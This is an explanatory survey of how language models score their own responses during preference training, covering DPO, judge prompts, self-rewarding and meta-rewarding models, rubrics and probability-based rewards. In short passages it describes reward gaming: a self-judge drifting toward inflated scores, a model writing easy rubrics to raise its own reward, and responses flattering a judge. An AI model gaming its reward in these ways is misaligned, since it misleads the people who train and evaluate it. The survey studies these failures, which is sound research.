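# Using a Language Model's Own Knowledge to Score Responses in Preference Training

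## Preference training and where its scores come from

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. Earlier stages teach the model to continue text and to follow instructions. Preference training then shifts probability towards better responses and away from worse ones. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, with the better response labelled "chosen" and the worse one labelled "rejected".

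Two candidate answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" might be that air scatters blue light more strongly than red and that the sky reflects the sea. Preference training requires someone or something to judge that the first answer is better. People can read both and choose. A reward model, which is a second network and usually a language model itself, can give each response a number after learning from many human choices. A stronger language model can compare the two answers if someone writes it an instruction to do so. In self-scoring, the judgement comes from the policy, which is the model being trained, or from an earlier copy of it.

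Scoring responses with the policy's own knowledge avoids the expense of human labels and the need to train and store another large network as a reward model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement*, add that the usual substitute for human labels, labels from a strong model such as GPT-4, is not always practical either. They hypothesize that even fairly weak models can tell good responses from bad ones to some degree, so the policy's existing knowledge may be enough. A self-score also changes along with the policy, while a reward model learns from a fixed set of responses. As training changes what the policy writes, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like the responses it learned from, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe as having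 to extrapolate rather than interpolate.

Having a policy score its own responses is still odd, for the same reason that schools do not let pupils mark their own exams. If the policy has learned the story about the sea from its training text, it will tend to both write that answer and score it highly, and training on the resulting label will reinforce the mistake. An outside judge might make different mistakes. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less and less human judgement, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that the less feedback depends on independent evidence, the more room there is for miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation of the score. Pan and colleagues also list self-preference among the biases of AI annotators, and in self-scoring nearly every response may be the annotator's own.

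### From preferences to a training loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$, namely the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). To train on preferences, one first needs a model of the preferences. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

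$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Chess ratings use the same idea, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the reward can be read as an Elo score.

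Given a reward, the aim is to earn a lot of it without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen earlier copy of the policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The objective includes this penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

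The older way to optimize this objective is to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Common implementations also train a value model, which Yang and colleagues describe as comparable in size to the policy, so training involves four large networks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, is derived by solving the objective analytically.

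Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward can move inside the logarithm, as a factor $e^{r/\beta}$ on the reference model, and once normalised that product is a probability distribution in its own right:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

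Computing $\pi^*$ directly is hopeless in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What is left is the implicit reward:

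$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. Implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt, but comparing them across prompts means little because the cancelled term varies from prompt to prompt.

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ for the margin between them. DPO looks for the policy under which the observed labels are most likely, which gives this loss and gradient for each pair:

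$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight, close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one. The weight is essential, because when Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarisation model without it, the model ended up repeating a single word over and over.

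### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the scattering answer a log-probability of −42 and the sea answer −40, which makes the wrong answer about seven times as likely. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the weight is 0.5.

After some training, the policy assigns the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −38 and −44. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−38 + 42) = 0.4, and the rejected answer's is 0.1 × (−44 + 40) = −0.4. The margin is therefore 0.8, the loss has fallen to about 0.37, and the weight has fallen to about 0.31. The pair still influences the policy, with somewhat more than half its original weight.

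That pull weakens but never quite stops, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this as a flaw. A pair with a single label looks like a unanimous verdict, even if one person in five would have disagreed. The Bradley-Terry model can fit unanimity only with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO keeps widening the margin, and in the limit the policy abandons the rejected response entirely whatever the value of $\beta$. Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimisation), gives the gap a finite target:

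$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

In the worked pair, the gap between the log-ratios is 8, and IPO's target at $\beta = 0.1$ is 5. IPO would therefore reduce the gap, while DPO would keep increasing it. The experiments behind IPO were toy problems with three or four possible actions, so they do little more than illustrate the mechanism. But the mechanism matters for self-scoring, where labels can be firm but wrong.

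A separate problem is that both losses depend only on the change from the reference model. If the reference log-probabilities were −42 for the correct answer and −30 for the sea answer, and training moved them to −40 and −36, the gap would again be 8, the margin 0.8 and the DPO loss 0.37. Yet the policy would still give the sea answer about 55 times the probability of the correct one. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that even the optimum of the penalised objective gives the rejected response the higher probability when the reference model's bias against the chosen one exceeds the true difference in reward divided by $\beta$. They also argue that DPO and reinforcement learning then pursue different objectives. This looks overstated, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry fit has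 one. Either way, a falling loss does not show that the policy has come to favour the chosen response.

### Offline and on-policy data

The formulas don't specify where the responses come from. In offline training, the pairs are fixed before training begins, and the responses often come from other models. On-policy responses come from the current policy or a recent checkpoint of it. Fully on-policy training requires querying a judge repeatedly during the run, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes as expensive. As a compromise, the paper samples and labels a whole batch before training starts or resumes.

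There is a theoretical reason to expect on-policy responses to work better. A fixed dataset contains only what its source tended to write, so if good responses were rare there, few comparisons carry any information about them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that an on-policy learner avoids this problem because each update moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, the number of pairs an offline learner needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, while the number on-policy DPO needs grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, those factors are 10,000 and about 4.6. But the proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes an oracle (an outside standard of quality) that labels every batch exactly as the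 Bradley-Terry model prescribes. A policy that labels its own pairs does not meet this assumption, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

Experiments on this question, and many on self-scoring, report results from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself. The judge tends to favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be verbose.

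Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. The win rate now swings only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The score still depends on one model's judgments against an opponent from 2023, so it is better for comparing training methods than for judging how good a model is today.

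Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used this measure to test whether fresh responses are better. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the same small preference model to label pairs of the dataset's existing responses and pairs of new responses from the policy. Length-controlled win rates after one round of DPO were as follows:

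| Starting model | Before training | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (before preference training) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Only the strongest starting model did better when trained on its own responses, and Phi-2 got worse. The order of training also mattered. After a first offline round, an on-policy round took Zephyr from 20.8% to 33.3%, while a second offline round took it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs diverse responses and later needs high-quality ones. Three small models are weak evidence for a theory of stages, but the results strongly suggest a simpler explanation, that a weak policy produces few responses worth choosing. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about preference training on fresh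 samples in general, which is limited to the responses the model can produce.

### The cycle

Most self-scoring methods put these parts together in the same way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, lay out the usual cycle:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every response.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response (chosen) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected).
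4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, taking the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Some methods also use the size of the scores in the loss, as an offset or a weight on each pair. The reference model changes each round, so the penalty keeps the policy near the previous round's model rather than the original, and small drifts can add up. The cycle can start with human help; Chen and colleagues, for example, begin with a model already trained on human preferences with DPO.

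A reward model or an outside judge can do the scoring in step 2 without changing the rest of the cycle. When the policy does the scoring, the score comes from one of three sources. First, the policy can write a judgement in reply to a judge prompt, an instruction to grade or compare responses, as self-rewarding language models do. Second, the probabilities it assigns to a response can supply the score without a written judgement. The implicit reward is the main example. Third, its confidence while writing, or the agreement among many of its samples, can stand in for quality. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) states the assumption behind each of these two measures, that confident or consistent answers are more often correct.

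## Asking the model to grade responses in words

The most direct way to get a score from a language model is to ask for one. A judge prompt contains the user's question, one or two responses and grading instructions. The model replies with a grade or a choice, often after a few sentences of reasoning. This needs no additional components, because grading a response is another instruction for the model to follow. But small differences in the wording of the prompt, and in how one interprets the reply, can determine whether the grade is meaningful.

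### Written principles and AI labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The assistant wrote two answers to each of about 183,000 prompts, most of them provocative. A second language model then received the two answers as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question, along with one principle chosen at random.

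For each label, Bai and colleagues took the probabilities that this second model gave to the two options and rescaled them to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.42 and 0.28, say, would become a label of 60% for (A) and 40% for (B). These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Bai and colleagues used them, together with human labels for helpfulness, to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. With too much training, it also gave odd responses, such as telling hostile users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

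The model that chose between the answers was not the one being trained, so this was AI feedback but not yet self-scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes AI feedback in statistical terms as using an AI's probability of preferring a response in place of a person's. This leaves open how well the two probabilities match and how the AI's bias affects later training.

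Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the same training procedure on human labels (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and on a language model's labels (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the RLAIF policy to its starting point 71% of the time and the RLHF policy 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI labeller was much larger than the policy, so the policy might simply have been learning from a better model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a labeller no larger than the policy, and people still preferred the result to the starting point 68% of the time.

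Even then, the labeller and the policy had gone through different fine-tuning. In a further experiment on helpful dialogue, they started as the same checkpoint. The labeller graded each response from 1 to 10, the grade served directly as the reward, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. This is self-scoring in the strict sense, with the advantage that humans evaluated the result. But the labeller stayed frozen throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when it changes along with the policy.

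### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, updated the judge during training. They started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and used 3,200 human-written examples to teach it to follow instructions and another 1,630 to teach it to grade answers.

Self-Rewarding Language Models uses a judge prompt that tells the model to add up points. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written in the voice of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expert and containing nothing extraneous. The model justifies its total in up to 100 words and then gives the score. None of the five criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is true, so a clear, well-organised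 answer that wrongly says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea could plausibly get four points.

Llama 2 had to learn to use this prompt, and nobody had written gradings for it to imitate. Open Assistant, the public dataset behind the 3,200 examples, has several human answers to many of its prompts, ranked by people. Yuan and colleagues had an early version of the model grade these answers, and kept a grading only if it put the answers in the same order as people had. They also threw out some of the 4s, because the model gave that grade so often. The judge's training therefore relied partly on human preferences, even though people labelled none of the later pairs.

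A fixed chat model wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four responses to each. The policy then graded every response three times, and the average became the score, so grades of 4, 4 and 5 gave 4.33. Yuan and colleagues paired the best and worst responses to each prompt, dropping the prompt if the two tied. The first round produced 3,964 pairs. Training on them with DPO turned the first model into the second, which produced 6,942 pairs to train the third. Claude 2, an outside model, had a small part in this. It compared successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop each training run.

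| | Instruction tuning only | Model 1 (with judging examples) | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval) | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, by pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
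| MT-Bench, other categories (of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to be verbose raised its score by about 14 points, so length could account for much of a ten-point gain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a factor. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and found, as GPT-4 had, that later models had a larger advantage. This supports the result somewhat, although people can also favor long answers.

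The model also became better at judging, which Yuan and colleagues emphasize because a judge that improves each round could keep the cycle going. But most of the improvement came from the 1,630 examples, which added 13.6 points of agreement with human rankings, while the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. Since those rounds contained no judging examples, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

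The judging examples also made the cycle productive. A model trained without them often failed to give its score in the right format, and when it succeeded the score was usually 4. It yielded only 541 usable pairs in its first round and 429 in its second, and its answers improved much less. Yuan and colleagues also tried having the model imitate 11,254 responses with perfect scores, with no rejected responses for contrast, but it did no better than before.

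The AlpacaEval win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% for the first model to 57.7% for the third. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has, and they note that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning. The judge prompt may also contribute, because points for relevance and organisation do little to distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one.

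### Choices in writing a judge prompt

Before settling on the additive prompt, Yuan and colleagues tried an older one that also used a five-point scale and asked for brief reasoning first. The older prompt described each grade as a category and had the model pick the one that fit, instead of checking one quality after another. With a model that hadn't been trained to judge, the additive prompt's grades agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs and the older prompt's on 26.6%. Ties may explain part of the older prompt's low agreement, but not all of it. Its grades had a negative rank correlation (−0.18) with the human rankings, so training on those grades would have pushed the policy toward responses that people ranked lower.

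Instead of asking for grades, one can ask the model which of two responses is better, as Bai and colleagues did. The judge then doesn't have to apply a grading scale consistently. But language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues found this bias especially strong in smaller labellers. To reduce it, they asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results.

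For small groups of responses, the number of calls to the judge gives little reason to choose absolute grading over comparisons. Four responses make six pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes twelve calls. Absolute grading can take one call per response, but single grades are noisy enough that Yuan and colleagues took three, which also comes to twelve calls for four responses. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so sixteen responses would need 240 calls.

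Lee and colleagues found that asking the model for reasons before its verdict consistently brought its labels closer to human preferences, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks. But once a model has written that answer (A) is better, it puts nearly all its probability on (A), which turns the soft label into a hard one. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by limiting such labels to between 40% and 60%, so that 98% became 60%. This keeps the direction of the verdict but discards nearly all of its apparent confidence. It still worked better than a looser limit of 20% to 80%, which suggests that the confidence carried little useful information. Another option is to sample several lines of reasoning and average the verdicts, which takes more model calls.

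### Ties, and finer scores from token probabilities

Whole-number grades cause trouble when most decent answers get a 4. Two responses with the same grade make no preference pair, even if the judge leans towards one of them. That leaning is often visible in the probabilities behind the grade. Suppose that the judge reads the two answers about the sky and, at the point where it must write a number, has these probabilities:

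| Answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light more | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| The sky reflects the sea | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

If the judge writes its most likely grade, both answers get a 4 and the pair is lost. If it samples one grade for each, the correct answer wins 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins 13% of the time, and the other 42% are ties. The expected grade separates them every time:

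$$s(x,y) = \sum_i i \cdot P(i \mid x, y)$$

For the first answer, the probability-weighted average grade is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. Lee and colleagues computed their 1-to-10 grades this way in the dialogue experiment. The average of many sampled grades approaches the same number, but averaging only three gives a rough estimate and takes more compute. If the judge reasons first, however, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote, so one sample of reasoning may not be enough.

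Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, do away with the scale altogether. Their method, Implicit Preference Optimization, is unrelated to identity preference optimisation, the squared loss with the same abbreviation. It asks a question such as whether a piece of code is correct and does what the user wanted, and requests only "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities of those two words as the first word of the reply:

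$$s(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the two answer words have raw probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, and other words have the rest, the score is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a correct Fibonacci function scores 0.67, and a version with an extra line that makes it return 2 instead of 1 scores 0.35. The scores don't have to be accurate as probabilities, and two good answers that score 0.9 and 0.8 can still make a preference pair.

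Garg and colleagues tested the score on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the better response the higher probability of "Yes" in 78% of cases, but gave it the higher grade on Yuan and colleagues' five-point scale in only 17%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the figures were 78% and 50%. The five-point figures are low partly because the judge often gave both responses the same grade and a tie counts as a failure, so a low figure doesn't mean that the model preferred the worse response. Ties do waste data, however, which gives the probability of "Yes" an advantage. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, did about equally well with the probability of "Yes" (83%) and with a direct choice between the two responses (81%), although the direct choice was much better in mathematics (73% against 60%).

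Results on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, are a bigger problem for the method. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct picked the better mathematical solution in 98% of RewardBench pairs but only 49% of RM-Bench pairs, which is no better than guessing. A model that could check mathematics would not do so much worse on RM-Bench. The RewardBench pairs probably differ in some visible way besides correctness, and the model used that difference to choose. A small model is also unlikely to be able to check a long solution before writing a single word.

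The question also has to suit the task. When Garg and colleagues used prompts meant for other kinds of tasks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 78% to 58%.

They then used the score for training, with four responses to each of 4,000 prompts and one round of DPO. On a version of AlpacaEval with an older opponent than GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 68.0% to 78.2%. Training on pairs from a dedicated reward model raised it to 77.4%, and training on pairs from five-point self-grades raised it to 69.6%. That is an impressive result for a score that needs only one word per response. But the average over five benchmarks rose only from 53.5 to 54.4, and each result comes from one run on at most 500 questions. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 7.8 to 13.2 on the same average, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its judgement. It still scored only 3.8%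 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing should give 25%, so much of its trouble was probably with producing a usable answer.

### Training the judge as well

In the self-rewarding cycle, the model trains on preference pairs for its answers but not for its judgements, so any improvement in judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs for the judgements by having the model judge them too. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, further trained on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each.

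In each round the model wrote seven responses to every prompt and graded each response 11 times with the additive prompt. The average grades gave a chosen and a rejected response, much as before. To stop answers from growing, the method chose the shortest response among those with nearly the best score, and rejected the longest among those with nearly the worst. The same gradings then supplied training data for the judge:

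1. Take the response whose 11 grades vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain.
2. Show the model two of the gradings, together with the original criteria, and ask which grading is more accurate. Do this for every pair of gradings and in both orders, which makes 110 comparisons for 11 gradings.
3. Give less weight to wins from the favoured position. If the grading in first place wins 70% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.3 and a win from second place 0.7.
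4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, so that every grading gets a strength of its own.
5. Pair the strongest grading with the weakest, and discard the pair if the chosen grading is too long.

DPO then trained the model on both kinds of pair. As a comparison, a second run used the self-rewarding cycle with the same kind of length rule but no training of the judge. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

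| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length rule | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Both runs gained at least ten points while answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. These results are much better evidence than the original win rates that a model can improve its answers by grading them. When an outside judge, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, picked the pairs for the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, lower than in either self-graded run, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

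It is less clear whether training the judge explains the extra four points. The two runs were 0.6 points apart after three rounds, and the gap widened in the fourth, although the judge had received no training since the second. The runs also differed in how strictly they applied the length rule. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

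The tests of judging are also mixed. One measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the best and worst responses each judge picked from its own ranking. The meta-rewarding judge led in the first three rounds, but by the fourth the two judges were level, at 64.5% and 64.4%. On pairs that GPT-4 had labelled beforehand, the meta-rewarding judge kept a lead, 57.4% to 53.0%. Its agreement with human rankings of human answers rose from 63.2% to 66.6% over the first two rounds, then fell to 63.0%.

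It made sense to stop training the judge after two rounds, because the model had come to favor high scores. In the first round, it preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time. In the second, it did so 98% of the time, almost regardless of the gradings' content. Training on such preferences mostly teaches the judge to give higher scores, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. It also started to give scores like 4.75 and 4.9, despite the instruction to use whole numbers. These fractions left some room to tell good answers apart. Another layer of judging would not obviously fix the bias, because the same model would be doing it.

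### Grading by rubric

A five-point prompt applies the same criteria to a poem and a tax question. Recent work often instead uses rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that can vary with the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a prominent example of a model that grades its own responses this way. According to Kimi's page about the model, K2 does this for tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can verify the result. It compares its responses in pairs. Some of the criteria are general, such as clarity and an objective tone, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. A few prohibit tricks that might win over a judge, such as opening with praise for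 the user's question or explaining why the response is good.

K2's critic also keeps learning during reinforcement learning. It trains on K2's responses to problems with checkable answers, so the correction comes from outside the model, unlike in meta-rewarding. This training is also meant to improve the critic's judgement of essays and conversation. That is plausible, but K2's overall performance can't show whether it happened, because the self-critic was one part of a very large training effort.

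Rubrics can have unwanted effects even when the judge applies them faithfully. K2's rules count phrases such as "I might be wrong" against a response and favour a single, decisive answer, and its developers concede that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. Such rules do address a real problem, because a weak and evasive response can pass shallow criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics, has a model look for these criteria, such as "Does not fabricate data", which a response that says nothing would satisfy. It also flags criteria that reward saying "I don't know" over making a reasonable assumption. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by contrast, recommends negative criteria to catch frequent or serious errors, alongside expert guidance and heavier weights for the most important criteria, such as factual correctness.

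The two are compatible if every prohibition comes with criteria that require substance. But removing all credit for admitting ignorance seems riskier when a model grades its own responses, because a model that is confidently wrong in an answer may be just as confidently wrong in grading it.

The model can write the rubric too. In the self-generated setup of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the model first lists criteria for a prompt and is told not to guess at the answer or reward length and polish. It then compares two responses on each criterion and names an overall winner. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) asks for a sentence or two of reasoning on each criterion, followed by no, half or full credit, and uses a scoring tool for some criteria. Scoring criteria separately also makes ties less common. Six criteria with three levels of credit each allow 13 different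 totals, even with equal weights.

Models need training to write good rubrics, just as they do to grade well. *C2* (2026) reports a blind check of 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in which 33.8% were ambiguous. After the model was trained to write rubrics that distinguish better responses from worse ones, that share fell to 5.0%, but the share with overly strict criteria rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

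A model rewarded for meeting its own rubric can also raise its reward by writing a rubric that almost any answer would meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write a rubric and then an answer. To guard against easy rubrics, it also bases the reward on how well the answer meets a second rubric, taken from an existing dataset, that the model cannot change.

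## Reading a score from response probabilities

Written grades require extra model calls and often tie. The probabilities a model assigns to a finished response take less compute to get, since one pass over the text gives the probability of every token. They are continuous, so two responses almost never get the same score. It is hard, however, to turn these probabilities into a score that is related to quality.

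### Why raw probability is a poor score

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are never above zero, so each extra token lowers the total. If they average −0.6 per token, a ten-token reply to the question about the sky scores −6 and a 200-token explanation scores −120. Ranking by this total would put "I'm not sure, sorry" ahead of almost any real answer.

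Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of the length effect, but the average still favours commonplace text. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had three strong language models pick out the best-written sentences in 10,000 outputs from a fine-tuned writing model. These sentences scored slightly lower than the others, with an average log-probability of −1.11 against −1.08.

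Training on the score adds to the problem. Suppose that the reward for each token is its log-probability under a frozen scoring model $\pi_s$. At any point in the text, the expected reward is

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi_s(v)$$

This is linear in the policy's probabilities $\pi(v)$, so the policy maximises it by putting all its probability on the token that is most likely under the scoring model. If the scoring model gives "blue" 40%, "grey" 35% and "bruised" 1% as the next word in a description of the sky, the best policy writes "blue" every time. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias. They consider one token at a time and leave out the penalty for straying from a reference model, which would keep the policy from collapsing completely onto one token.

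### The case for a reward in every language model

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives a theoretical argument that raw probability is a reward. The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's actions. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each token is an action. Li and colleagues show that predicting the next token, the ordinary training objective of a language model, is mathematically the same as one method of inverse reinforcement learning.

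It follows that one can read a reward off the model's logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The logit $Q(s,a)$ stands for the reward of writing token $a$ after text $s$, plus the value of everything that can follow. Subtracting the value of what follows leaves the reward of the token itself:

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

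Here $s_h$ is the text before token $h$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. Over a whole response, the $V$ terms cancel in pairs and the rewards sum to $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x) + V(x)$. Because $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, this "endogenous reward" ranks responses to the same prompt exactly as raw log-probability does.

Pan and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes the training text comes from near-optimal experts. This is a strong assumption for text from the internet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for factual errors that fit the patterns it has learned. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same idea, argues that, under certain assumptions, the recovered reward is the only one of its kind that fits the data. But even a unique explanation of why people wrote what they wrote does not measure how good the text is.

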